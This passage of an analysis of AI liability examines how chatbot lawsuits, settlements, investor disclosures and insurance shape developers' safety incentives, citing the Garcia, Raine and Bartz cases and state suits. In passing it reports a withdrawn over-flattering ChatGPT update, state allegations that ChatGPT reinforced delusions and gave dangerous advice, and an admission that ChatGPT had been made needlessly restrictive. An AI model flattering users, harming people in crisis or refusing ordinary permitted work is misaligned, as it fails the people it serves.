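| Garcia, 22 October 2024 | Announces stricter filters for minors and a notice after an hour of chatting | 22 October 2024 | 0 |
| Garcia | Announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | 12 December 2024 | 51 |
| Garcia | Introduces activity reports for parents | 25 March 2025 | 154 |
| Garcia | Says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s | 29 October 2025 | 372 |
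| Garcia | Deadline for ending that chat | 25 November 2025 | 399 |
| Raine, 26 August 2025 | Publishes an account of its safeguards for people in crisis | 26 August 2025 | 0 |
| Raine | Promises parental controls within a month | 2 September 2025 | 7 |
| Raine | Launches parental controls | 29 September 2025 | 34 |
| Raine | Reports that an updated model handles distress better | 27 October 2025 | 62 |
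| Raine | Begins estimating users' ages | 20 January 2026 | 147 |
| Raine | Lets adults name a trusted contact | 7 May 2026 | 254 |
| Raine | Describes summaries that carry warning signs between chats | 14 May 2026 | 261 |

Some of these changes were substantial. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that may alert a friend or relative when automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk.

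OpenAI released parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, less than half its median release cycle. The Raines had asked the court for both these controls and independent audits, but nothing in the table resembles the audits.

### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

Character.AI announced changes, including new filters, on the day Garcia sued. Designing and testing filters takes more than a day, so the company must have prepared the changes beforehand. It may have expected a lawsuit or been responding to the death itself, and the dates alone don't show which.

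OpenAI had also begun changing ChatGPT before the Raines sued. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published 22 days before the suit, set out its aim to help people without trying to hold their attention. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said the work it was announcing was already under way.

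OpenAI seems to have spoken sooner than it intended. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company said it had planned to wait until after its next major update, but that recent "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in crises had changed its mind. The statement did not mention the lawsuit. It is less clear whether the company built anything sooner.

Both companies were also under pressure from journalists and governments, as the next table shows.

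| Date | Other pressure |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | *The New York Times* reports on the death of Garcia's son |
| 12 December 2024 | The Texas attorney general announces an investigation of Character.AI and other companies |
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters reports that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots flirt with children |
| 25 August 2025 | Attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions write to AI companies about children's safety |
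| 26 August 2025 | *The New York Times* reports on Adam Raine's death |
| 5 September 2025 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and the Raines testify at a Senate hearing |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |
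| 28 October 2025 | Senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| 5 November 2025 | New York's law on AI companions takes effect |
| 1 January 2026 | California's law takes effect |

Several changes came close enough to these events to suggest that firms were responding to them. OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages on the day of the Senate hearing. Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for minors one day after the senators introduced their bill. It attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators, but a company facing lawsuits has good reason not to say that they influenced it. Its earlier announcement, on 12 December 2024, came on the same day as the Texas investigation and three days after two more families sued it.

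The lawsuits also helped create some of the other pressures. Garcia and the Raines testified at the hearing because of what had happened to their children, but their complaints had already made the conversations public and put the companies' design choices at issue. Goldberg and Zipursky describe this interaction. A lawsuit may have prompted the regulator's letter that was the immediate reason for a change.

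Internal company records would be better evidence. If engineering plans from July 2025 already scheduled parental controls for September, the Raines' suit did not cause that launch. If the project was due in 2026 and managers moved it up in the last week of August, the suit or the publicity around it was probably the reason. The plaintiffs may obtain such records in discovery, but the advice companies receive from their lawyers, which could show the effect of liability most directly, is normally confidential.

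Comparing companies would also help. Meta said on 29 August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide and self-harm with teenagers, although it did not face a suit like the Raines'. That suggests press reports and political pressure can be enough to prompt a change. But Meta may have feared being sued next, just as device makers cut back when a competitor was sued. The best comparison would be between companies that face similar public pressure but differ in their exposure to American lawsuits, for example because one operates mainly abroad.

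The present evidence suggests that the suits led the companies to make some changes sooner and added to the pressure for others, but it is too weak to show that the companies would have done nothing without them.

### Defensive responses

A company can also reduce its liability without reducing the danger, such as by keeping fewer records of the danger. In 2014 Anton Valukas, a lawyer General Motors hired to investigate its faulty ignition switches, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Ramakrishnan's warning that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating risks is therefore plausible, though nobody has measured the effect in AI.

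Galasso and Luo's device study shows why companies might prefer to keep reports of harm private. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration collected 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database that the public could not see. More public reports made a lawsuit more likely, but more hidden reports did not. An AI developer that published every incident could expect more lawsuits than a rival that published none, even if their models were equally safe.

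Terms of service can shift blame to the user. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms by using ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI wrote those terms before the lawsuit, so they were not a response to it, but forbidding a suicidal person from discussing suicide protects the company much more than the user.

Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. A mother from Texas told the Senate hearing that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms when he was 15, and that those terms limited its liability to $100. The company denied ever claiming that her case was worth at most $100. Such clauses are weaker against minors, who can often cancel contracts they have signed. Where the clauses hold, they reduce the chance that a company will pay large damages. They also keep decisions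 private, so other developers learn nothing about what counts as reasonable care.

Companies may also withdraw features that help most users. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat protects teenagers who might come to harm, but takes the product away from those who used it safely. On 14 October 2025, 49 days after the Raines sued, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He said the company would relax the restrictions now that it had better tools. This correction was much quicker than the recovery of the implant market, which took years and an act of Congress.

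### Little sign of an effect on large-scale dangers

All the product changes in the table concern conversations with individual users, as does the clearest sign that litigation may have affected testing. In a 2026 update on its mental health work, OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations with a distressed user, and on the same page gave news of the coordinated lawsuits in California.

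There is no similar public record of a lawsuit changing how a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies on such testing in 2023, before anyone had sued them over a disaster of this kind. Fear of future liability may have contributed, but the companies had also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that July, and many of their researchers were worried about these dangers.

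The chatbot suits involved a grieving family, a record of the conversations and a feature the company could change within weeks. None of these exists for a disaster that has not happened, so a developer has to act on its own estimate of the risk. Competition can discourage precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy on severe risks to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly, which would also give future plaintiffs a written record of the decision.

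## What settlements, early rulings and test trials tell other developers

Most lawsuits end without a judgment, so a developer estimating its own legal risk has to learn mainly from what happens earlier in other companies' cases. Here, a signal is public information that changes another developer's estimate of its chance of being held liable (q in the discounting formula), the expected damages (D) or the time until payment (T).

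Other developers can learn from a lawsuit long before it reaches judgment. In the first prominent suit over a chatbot user's death, a judge made an important ruling after seven months, less than three of OpenAI's release cycles. But early rulings are tentative, and developers learn almost nothing from many settlements except that the defendant wanted the case to end.

### Why cases settle, and which ones don't

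Suppose a family sues a company over a death, and both sides expect damages of $10 million if the family wins. The family's lawyers put its chance of winning at 60%, the company's lawyers put it at 50%, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. The family then expects to gain $5 million from a trial, and the company expects to lose $6 million. Both would prefer any settlement between those amounts to a trial. If the family's lawyers put its chance at 80%, the family would want at least $7 million, the company would refuse, and the case would go to trial.

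In general, a case goes to trial when

(p − d) × A > C

where p is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning, d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, A is the expected award, and C is what the two sides would save by settling.

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) explains why tried cases are unrepresentative. When the evidence clearly favours one side, lawyers on both sides usually predict similar outcomes and settle, so the cases that reach trial tend to be doubtful ones. If both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances accurately, plaintiffs should win about half of these trials, whether the law is strict or lenient. A developer that saw plaintiffs win half of all chatbot trials therefore could not conclude that half of all injured users would win.

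The stakes are rarely equal when one company faces many suits. OpenAI faced 33 suits in the San Francisco group by December 2026. Suppose that losing the first trial would add $1 million to the cost of settling each of the other 32. With an even chance of losing, the company would pay up to $16 million more to avoid that trial, so it would now accept the more optimistic family's demand for $7 million. A company in this position has good reason to settle its weakest cases and try its strongest, which would make the law look more favorable to developers than it is. Marc Galanter described this advantage of "repeat players" in 1974.

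Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee (2014) are more optimistic in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*. They show that, in the standard models of settlement, a change in the law that favours plaintiffs still tends to raise the share of trials they win. A developer could therefore learn something from a trend in that share, but it would need many trials to see one, and suits over harm from chatbots have not produced nearly enough.

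### What outsiders can learn from a settlement

Even when the amount is public, it is hard to interpret. A $5.5 million settlement could reflect roughly an even chance of losing $10 million or a one-in-twenty chance of losing $100 million. These would have very different implications for a developer whose evidence is better or worse than the settling company's. The company may also have paid extra to keep embarrassing documents out of a trial.

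Other developers can learn a little from a settlement's date. If a defendant settles soon after losing an important ruling, the ruling probably raised its estimate of what it would have to pay. Conduct terms, which are promises to change a product or practice, can be more useful because they describe precautions that a company has accepted as workable. But these terms are bargained over, so a plaintiff may give up an important safeguard for more money, and a defendant may offer one it had already planned to build.

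Settling defendants usually deny fault, and nobody has to explain which claims were strong. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars parties from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid. The rule encourages settlement but makes it harder for one company's deal to become a legal standard for others.

How much the public learns about a settlement depends on the type of case. A judge has to approve a class action settlement, in which a few plaintiffs settle on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim, so the main terms become public. State attorneys general normally announce their settlements. Settlements over a death or injury are usually with individual families, and these are often confidential.

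Settlements also leave courts with fewer chances to clarify the law. Owen Fiss made this objection in *Against Settlement* (1984), arguing that courts exist to interpret the law as well as to end disputes. The parties have little reason to care about clarifying the law. A developer that takes a case to appeal pays for years of litigation, while its competitors can use the resulting guidance for free. If it settles, it saves that money, and its competitors remain unsure what reasonable care requires. Guidance would therefore still come late even if courts worked faster.

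### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024, about eight months after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The defendants were the company behind Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both men. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

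Other developers could learn from the complaint that plaintiffs' lawyers would attack a chatbot's design, including its human-like characters and weak age checks, and that founders and business partners might become defendants. They could learn much less about whether such claims would succeed, because anyone can make an allegation.

The more important signal came on 21 May 2025, 211 days later, when Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She allowed Garcia to treat Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but she was not prepared to accept that so early in the case. She also let several claims against Google continue.

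The ruling had limited legal force, because a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges and Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. But it departed from the most common view in earlier cases, that software on its own is not a product, so a developer's lawyers could no longer expect to end a similar suit cheaply on that ground.

Even a modest change in this expectation can affect how much a developer spends on safety. Suppose a developer thought there was a 50% chance that courts would treat chatbots as products. It put its chance of liability at 40% if they did and 10% if they didn't, or 25% overall. If the ruling raised the 50% estimate to 65%, the overall chance of liability would rise to 29.5%. With $100 million in expected damages, a three-year delay and a 12% discount rate, the safety tests in the earlier example would then be worth $21.0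 million instead of $17.8 million. These numbers are invented, but the ruling could have this effect years before anyone paid damages.

The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, more than 14 months after Garcia sued and about ten months before the planned trial. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's suit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

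Other developers could learn from this that even a company as rich as Google would rather settle than face a jury in these cases, but they could not learn the settlement amount. They also got no answer on causation, which OpenAI disputes in the Raines' case, and no appeal court decided whether Judge Conway was right. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for minors, so outsiders could not tell whether Garcia's lawyers had won any further changes.

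Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasted the decision to settle with the choice of the social media companies, which were then weeks away from trial. The May 2025 ruling was still the most useful result of *Garcia* for other developers. Lawyers can cite it in later cases despite the settlement.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

A copyright case against Anthropic produced a much clearer signal in about the same time. In August 2024 three authors sued the company in San Francisco for copying books to train its models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that this did not excuse downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library. In July he certified a class of copyright owners, so one trial could decide the claims over all the pirated books. The parties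 signed a settlement term sheet in August, about a year after the suit began.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action. The deal covered 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, before lawyers' fees and costs, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By April 2026, copyright owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works.

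Anthropic could calculate its potential liability because copyright law allows statutory damages, which are amounts set by law that a plaintiff can claim without proving a loss. The table shows these amounts multiplied by the number of works in the settlement.

| Amount per work | What it represents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Lowest award for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Usual minimum | $362 million |
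| About $3,000 | Settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Usual maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The range of possible damages is still very wide, and the law largely lets the jury choose the amount. But Judge Alsup noted that $750 was the most common award in copyright cases, which gave both sides a reference point. They also had a list of works and records of what Anthropic had downloaded. Class certification made the worst outcome a realistic threat, because a single verdict could have applied to every work on the list.

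Any developer that used the same pirate libraries could repeat this calculation. Music publishers seem to have made a similar one when they sued Anthropic in January 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* put their potential claim at more than $3 billion for over 20,000 songs, which matches the maximum of $150,000 a song.

Injury claims against chatbot developers are hard to settle as a class. No statute sets a fixed amount of damages for a teenager's death, and a developer does not know how many users it has harmed. Each plaintiff also has a different medical history and different conversations with the chatbot. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposures, illnesses and circumstances varied. A class of people harmed by ChatGPT would face the same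 difficulty, so lawyers usually bring such claims individually and courts coordinate them.

Even the signal from *Bartz* had limits. The settlement ended claims over Anthropic's past copying but did not cover its models' outputs or anything it did on or after 25 August 2025. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* noted that the deal set no precedent for the industry. The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, and several people then appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

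The size of the settlement may also have reassured some developers. By the time the court approved it, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than 600 times what it had agreed to pay. A developer could conclude that taking pirated books was expensive but survivable. It could also learn from Judge Alsup's ruling that it could avoid the same claim by buying the books, while no chatbot case has yet given developers such simple guidance.

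### The social media cases

The litigation over social media addiction is the most complete precedent for the chatbot cases. Young people, parents, school districts and states accused Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of designing their apps to keep children using them despite the harm. In October 2022 a federal panel gathered the first group of suits into an MDL before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. California state courts handled others in a separate JCCP in Los Angeles.

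The companies first asked the judges to dismiss the cases, and the judges ruled differently. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles rejected the product liability claims but allowed negligence claims to continue. A month later, Judge Gonzalez Rogers examined the apps feature by feature and let some product liability claims proceed, including those over age checks and parental controls. After a year of litigation, another company could see that these design choices were legally risky, but not which legal test would apply to them.

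Both judges also had to consider Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. OpenAI would find it harder to use this defense because ChatGPT writes its own messages. Chatbot developers may therefore be more exposed to liability than the social media cases suggest, though proving that a chatbot caused a particular death could be just as hard as proving that Instagram did.

#### The first bellwether trials

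A bellwether trial avoids part of the problem Priest and Klein identified, because a judge or the lawyers choose the case in advance. But the parties can still settle the chosen case. Snap and TikTok both settled shortly before the first trial in Los Angeles, Snap for an undisclosed sum and TikTok without releasing details (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*, 2026). Meta and YouTube went to trial.

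On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That was a separate suit by the state, not a bellwether.

The $6 million award was tiny for Meta, which took in about that much revenue every 15 minutes in 2025. The verdict mattered more as evidence that jurors would blame an app's design for a young person's mental illness. A chatbot developer could reasonably raise its estimate of q in response, but it had much less reason to multiply $6 million by the number of people suing.

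The 3M earplug litigation shows that verdicts in bellwether (test) trials can be a poor guide to the value of other claims. 3M lost 10 of its 16 bellwether trials, and juries awarded 13 plaintiffs a total of about $265 million, or roughly $20 million each. Even if only 200,000 people had shared the later $6 billion settlement equally, each would have received $30,000. Bellwether plaintiffs often have unusually strong evidence, and many other claimants may have none.

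A school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, brought the first federal bellwether in the social media cases. All four companies settled with the district after the March verdicts, so the case never reached a jury. The district had sought more than $60 million for a 15-year mental health programme, according to Newswav's *Meta, TikTok settle bombshell case over children's mental health crisis*. The companies kept the terms private, even though the case was supposed to help value about 1,200 similar ones. Legal Reader quoted the district's lawyers as saying they would focus on the remaining districts.

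#### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' federal suit against Meta, filed in October 2023, reached trial in August 2026. According to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), the trial included consumer protection claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, and claims by 29 states that Meta had collected young children's data without proper consent. The Journal reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying when the parties settled.

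The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced Meta's settlement with the states on 26 August. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) put the maximum payment at $18 billion. Meta would pay over ten years, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement "peanuts". If Meta paid the full amount in ten equal yearly instalments, starting a year after the deal, the payments would be worth about $10.2 billion at a 12% discount rate. Each instalment would be just under 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

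The conduct terms were unusually detailed. Meta promised a default two-hour daily limit for teenagers, no push notifications during weekday school hours, stronger age checks and better parental controls. It said most of the terms would last ten years. Meta also urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, since teenagers who meet restrictions on one app move to another. A company that has accepted a costly precaution has a commercial reason to want competitors to do the same, which can spread a safety measure faster than a court could.

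Meta's settlement with the states still needed court approval, and it left out Florida and New Mexico. It also did not directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, as noted in EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Other companies therefore learned how much it cost to settle with most of the states, but not how much the litigation would cost in total.

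The next table compares how long the main signals took to appear in these three disputes. The last column divides that time by 76 days, OpenAI's median release cycle.

| Signal | Starting point | Wait | OpenAI release cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*: ruling on the product claims | Complaint | 7 months | 3 |
| *Garcia*: settlement | Complaint | 14 months | 6 |
| *Bartz*: ruling on fair use | Complaint | 10 months | 4 |
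| *Bartz*: term sheet | Complaint | 12 months | 5 |
| Social media: first federal ruling on design claims | Creation of the MDL | 13 months | 5 |
| Social media: first bellwether verdict | Creation of the MDL | 41 months | 17 |
| Social media: Meta's settlement with the states | States' complaint | 34 months | 14 |

The early rulings came soon enough to influence models that developers were still planning when the suits began. The verdict and the Meta settlement came too late for those models, but both concerned design choices that companies can repeat for years, such as how to check ages and how hard to push users to stay. A developer of a new chatbot in late 2026 could still learn from both outcomes.

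### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, 49 days after the Meta settlement, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, linked the suits to the Meta deal as part of the states' turn from social media to AI. After the settlement, Washington, D.C.'s attorney general, Brian Schwalb, had said of Meta, "It will not be the last" (News From The States).

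The states reused much of the case against Meta. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and misled the public about its safety. They also make claims specific to chatbots, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it already had strong protections for young users and wanted industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

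Consumer protection law removes some of the obstacles that families face. A state seeking penalties for deception generally has to prove that OpenAI misled consumers, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can try to do this by comparing the company's public statements with its internal test results. The penalties also resemble statutory damages. Arizona, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so 100,000 violations could cost $1 billion. The total could vary widely depending on whether each user, each conversation or each misleading statement counts as a violation, which the parties are likely to dispute.

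The states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT. Some of their demands go much further and would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would cover future models, as would the changes the Raines asked for. A judge may doubt that a law against deceiving consumers gives a court power over AI research, so these demands are weak evidence of what courts will do, though stronger evidence of what some attorneys general will ask for.

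OpenAI faces pressure from other states too. Florida, which had stayed out of the Meta deal, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 for negligence, product liability and deceptive practices (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). Eleven days later, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The same number of attorneys general sued Meta in 2023. Most of the 42 states had not sued OpenAI by mid-October, but the size of the investigation gives other developers an early indication of how far the litigation could spread.

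In early 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, the first suit by a state against an AI chatbot company. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that companies with chatbots had begun changing their policies to prepare for possible investigations. This is some evidence that a suit against one company can affect others within months, though the changes may be purely defensive.

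### What companies must tell investors

Before a lawsuit ends, a company's accounts can sometimes show how seriously it takes the case. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss that is probable and can be reasonably estimated. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company must describe it and either estimate the range or state that it cannot make an estimate.

Suppose a developer expects to lose a group of suits and thinks it will pay between $100 million and $500 million, with no amount in that range more likely than another. It must record $100 million now. If a further loss is reasonably possible and large enough to matter to investors, it must also disclose that it could lose up to $400 million more. A competitor facing similar claims could then adjust its own estimate without waiting for a verdict.

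Securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares to report every quarter, about as often as OpenAI releases models, and to describe important lawsuits and risks. A private company may follow the same accounting rules without showing its accounts to outsiders. Until 2026, most of what frontier developers expected to lose in court was therefore hidden or hard to pick out in the accounts of a much larger company such as Google.

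SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI, published its first quarterly report in August 2026. The company had recorded $354 million for litigation losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable" (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). Its disputes concerned privacy, patents, content moderation on the social network X and sexualised deepfakes made with Grok (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026).

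An outsider cannot tell how much of the $354 million relates to AI. A competitor estimating its own liability for deepfakes would need that figure more than the total.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public. The filing contains more than 90 pages of risks, including "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Anthropic had already agreed to pay $1.5 billion, but it still told investors that courts had not authoritatively settled how copyright law applies to training AI models, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

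Such warnings are weak signals because companies have a strong incentive to list every risk they can think of. If the share price later falls, investors may sue over a risk the company left out. Satter, Wang and Dastin, reporting for Reuters on SpaceX's warnings about Grok, cautioned that listing an outcome did not mean the company expected it. A recorded loss is more informative because it reduces reported profit, but companies often don't decide that they can estimate one until settlement talks are well advanced.

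Companies also have a good reason to report a single total for many cases. If OpenAI disclosed that it had set aside $20 million for the Raines' suit, the family's lawyers would probably refuse to settle for less. The body that writes American accounting standards proposed more detailed disclosure in 2008 and again in 2010, but dropped the project in 2012 after companies and their lawyers objected that the disclosures would help plaintiffs.

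## Insurance as a yearly price on distant liability

A company that insures itself against lawsuits pays for the risk long before any court awards damages. The insurer usually sets the premium for one year and can change it at renewal. At its median pace, OpenAI makes about five releases during a policy year, compared with 14 during the median wait for a federal trial. Insurance could therefore give developers a current price for dangers that courts may not rule on until the 2030s. But so far, insurers have mostly either covered AI risks without pricing them or asked regulators for permission to exclude them.

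### From future damages to a premium

An insurer begins with the claims it expects to pay. It can charge somewhat less than that because it invests the money until the claims fall due, but it adds something for its costs and for the chance that its estimate is too low. A simple version of the calculation is

P = (1 + u) × L / (1 + r)^T + e

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the premium for one year.
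- L is the total the insurer expects to pay in claims from that year.
- T is the number of years until it pays them.
- r is the yearly return it earns in the meantime.
- u is the uncertainty loading, an extra charge in case L is too low.
- e covers the insurer's expenses and profit.

Suppose a developer buys $100 million of cover, and the insurer estimates a 5% chance of a claim for the full amount. The expected loss, L, is then $5 million. If the insurer would pay the claim after five years and earns 5% a year on its investments, it needs $3.9 million today. A loading of 50% raises this to $5.9 million, and adding $1 million for expenses and profit makes the premium $6.9 million.

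If extra safety tests costing $2 million a year would cut the chance of a claim from 5% to 3%, the same formula gives a premium of $4.5 million. The tests are worth buying if the insurer lowers the premium by at least $2 million, or 29%. The table compares what the developer would save in four situations.

| Situation | Value of the tests to the developer | Does it buy them? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, 12% discount rate | $1.1 million | No |
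| Insurer passes on the whole saving | $2.4 million | Yes |
| Insurer passes on half the saving | $1.2 million | No |
| Insurer cannot tell whether the developer tests | Nothing | No |

Insurance strengthens the incentive in the second row for two reasons. First, the insurer discounts future losses at 5%, compared with the 12% used for the developer in the earlier discounting model, and it charges extra for uncertainty. Second, the premium comes out of this year's budget, so even a manager who expects to leave before any judgment has to budget for it.

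In the last row, insurance makes the developer less careful because the insurer pays for the accident. Insurers call this moral hazard. They limit it by making the client pay the first part of any loss, by inspecting the client, or by refusing cover to companies that skip certain precautions. An insurer could also require notice of each new model instead of waiting for the renewal. Some risk stays with the company in any case. California, for example, does not let companies insure against punitive damages.

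### Which year's policy pays

An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victims sue much later. A claims-made policy covers claims that people bring during the policy year, usually only if the conduct came after an agreed date. The general liability policies that most businesses buy are normally occurrence policies. Cover for professional errors, cyberattacks and directors' decisions is normally claims-made.

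In the slow lawsuit described earlier, a developer releases a model in January 2027, someone suffers an injury in January 2028, and the suit follows in January 2030. Suppose the developer retired the model in mid-2028. Under an occurrence policy, the insurer for 2028 pays, and it cannot retroactively charge more for that year. Under a claims-made policy, the insurer for 2030 pays, if the developer still has one. By then the insurer may have stopped covering retired models, or moved the agreed date forward so that the 2027 release falls outside the policy. A developer that closes can buy an extension for late claims, known as tail cover, but a bankrupt one may have no money for it. The victim can then collect only from the company's remaining assets.

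The type of policy also affects how soon the developer pays for a danger. The premium for an occurrence policy has to cover injuries from this year that nobody will sue over until 2030. The premium for a claims-made policy covers only the claims the insurer expects this year, so a new developer's premium may start low and rise as lawsuits arrive. The developer can foresee those increases, but it again discounts a distant cost at its own rate.

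Occurrence policies are therefore better for deterrence, but insurers find them harder to price. In the 1980s the industry introduced a claims-made version of the general liability policy, partly because asbestos and pollution claims were arriving decades after insurers had sold the policies.

### Pricing without a record of losses

Insurers normally estimate L from past claims, which accumulate only as fast as litigation proceeds. The middle lawsuit described earlier ends 5.2 years after release, by which time OpenAI would have released about 25 more models. An insurer learns some things sooner than the public, since clients report claims when they receive them and the insurer knows the amount of any confidential settlement it pays. But large claims are rare. If six developers each had a 5% chance of a large claim each year, an insurer that covered all six would wait more than three years,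 on average, for the first.

The few known losses differ enormously in size. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) gives examples ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay over false information from its chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Averaging such figures does very little to predict the size of the next claim.

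Many losses from AI may also occur at once. Insurers can afford to cover house fires because few of their customers' houses burn in the same week, but thousands of businesses may use the same model and suffer from the same fault. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could not afford a mistake by one provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard conditions for an insurable risk. According to Allen, AI failed three, raised significant difficulties on five and met one.

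Safety evaluations could fill part of the gap because a developer can run them before release. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT gave fewer bad responses in sensitive conversations after an update. An insurer could reasonably expect fewer claims as a result, but it could not assume that claims would fall by the same percentage. It would also need to know how often a bad response leads to an injury, how often the victim sues, and whether the tests include the kind of long conversation that preceded Adam Raine's death. For the most capable models, an insurer may not be able to run its own tests. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted access and benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

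Incident reports outnumber lawsuits. Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from the year before. People also used AI more, so the increase does not show that the rate of incidents rose. Developers also have a reason to report little, because public reports can attract lawsuits, as they did for makers of medical devices. Insurers could collect reports in confidence, but plaintiffs might still try to obtain them in discovery.

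Audits of a developer's procedures go out of date more slowly, because the same managers and testing rules may still be in place for the next five models. But nobody yet knows how many claims a given procedure prevents, and finding out requires the missing loss records.

These substitutes are better at ranking developers than at setting the overall price. An insurer that knows only that one developer is safer than another can still charge the safer one less, and that discount rewards the precaution. Good evidence can also reduce the uncertainty loading. In the example, if the insurer lowered the loading from 50% to 25% because of the tests, the developer would save another $600,000.

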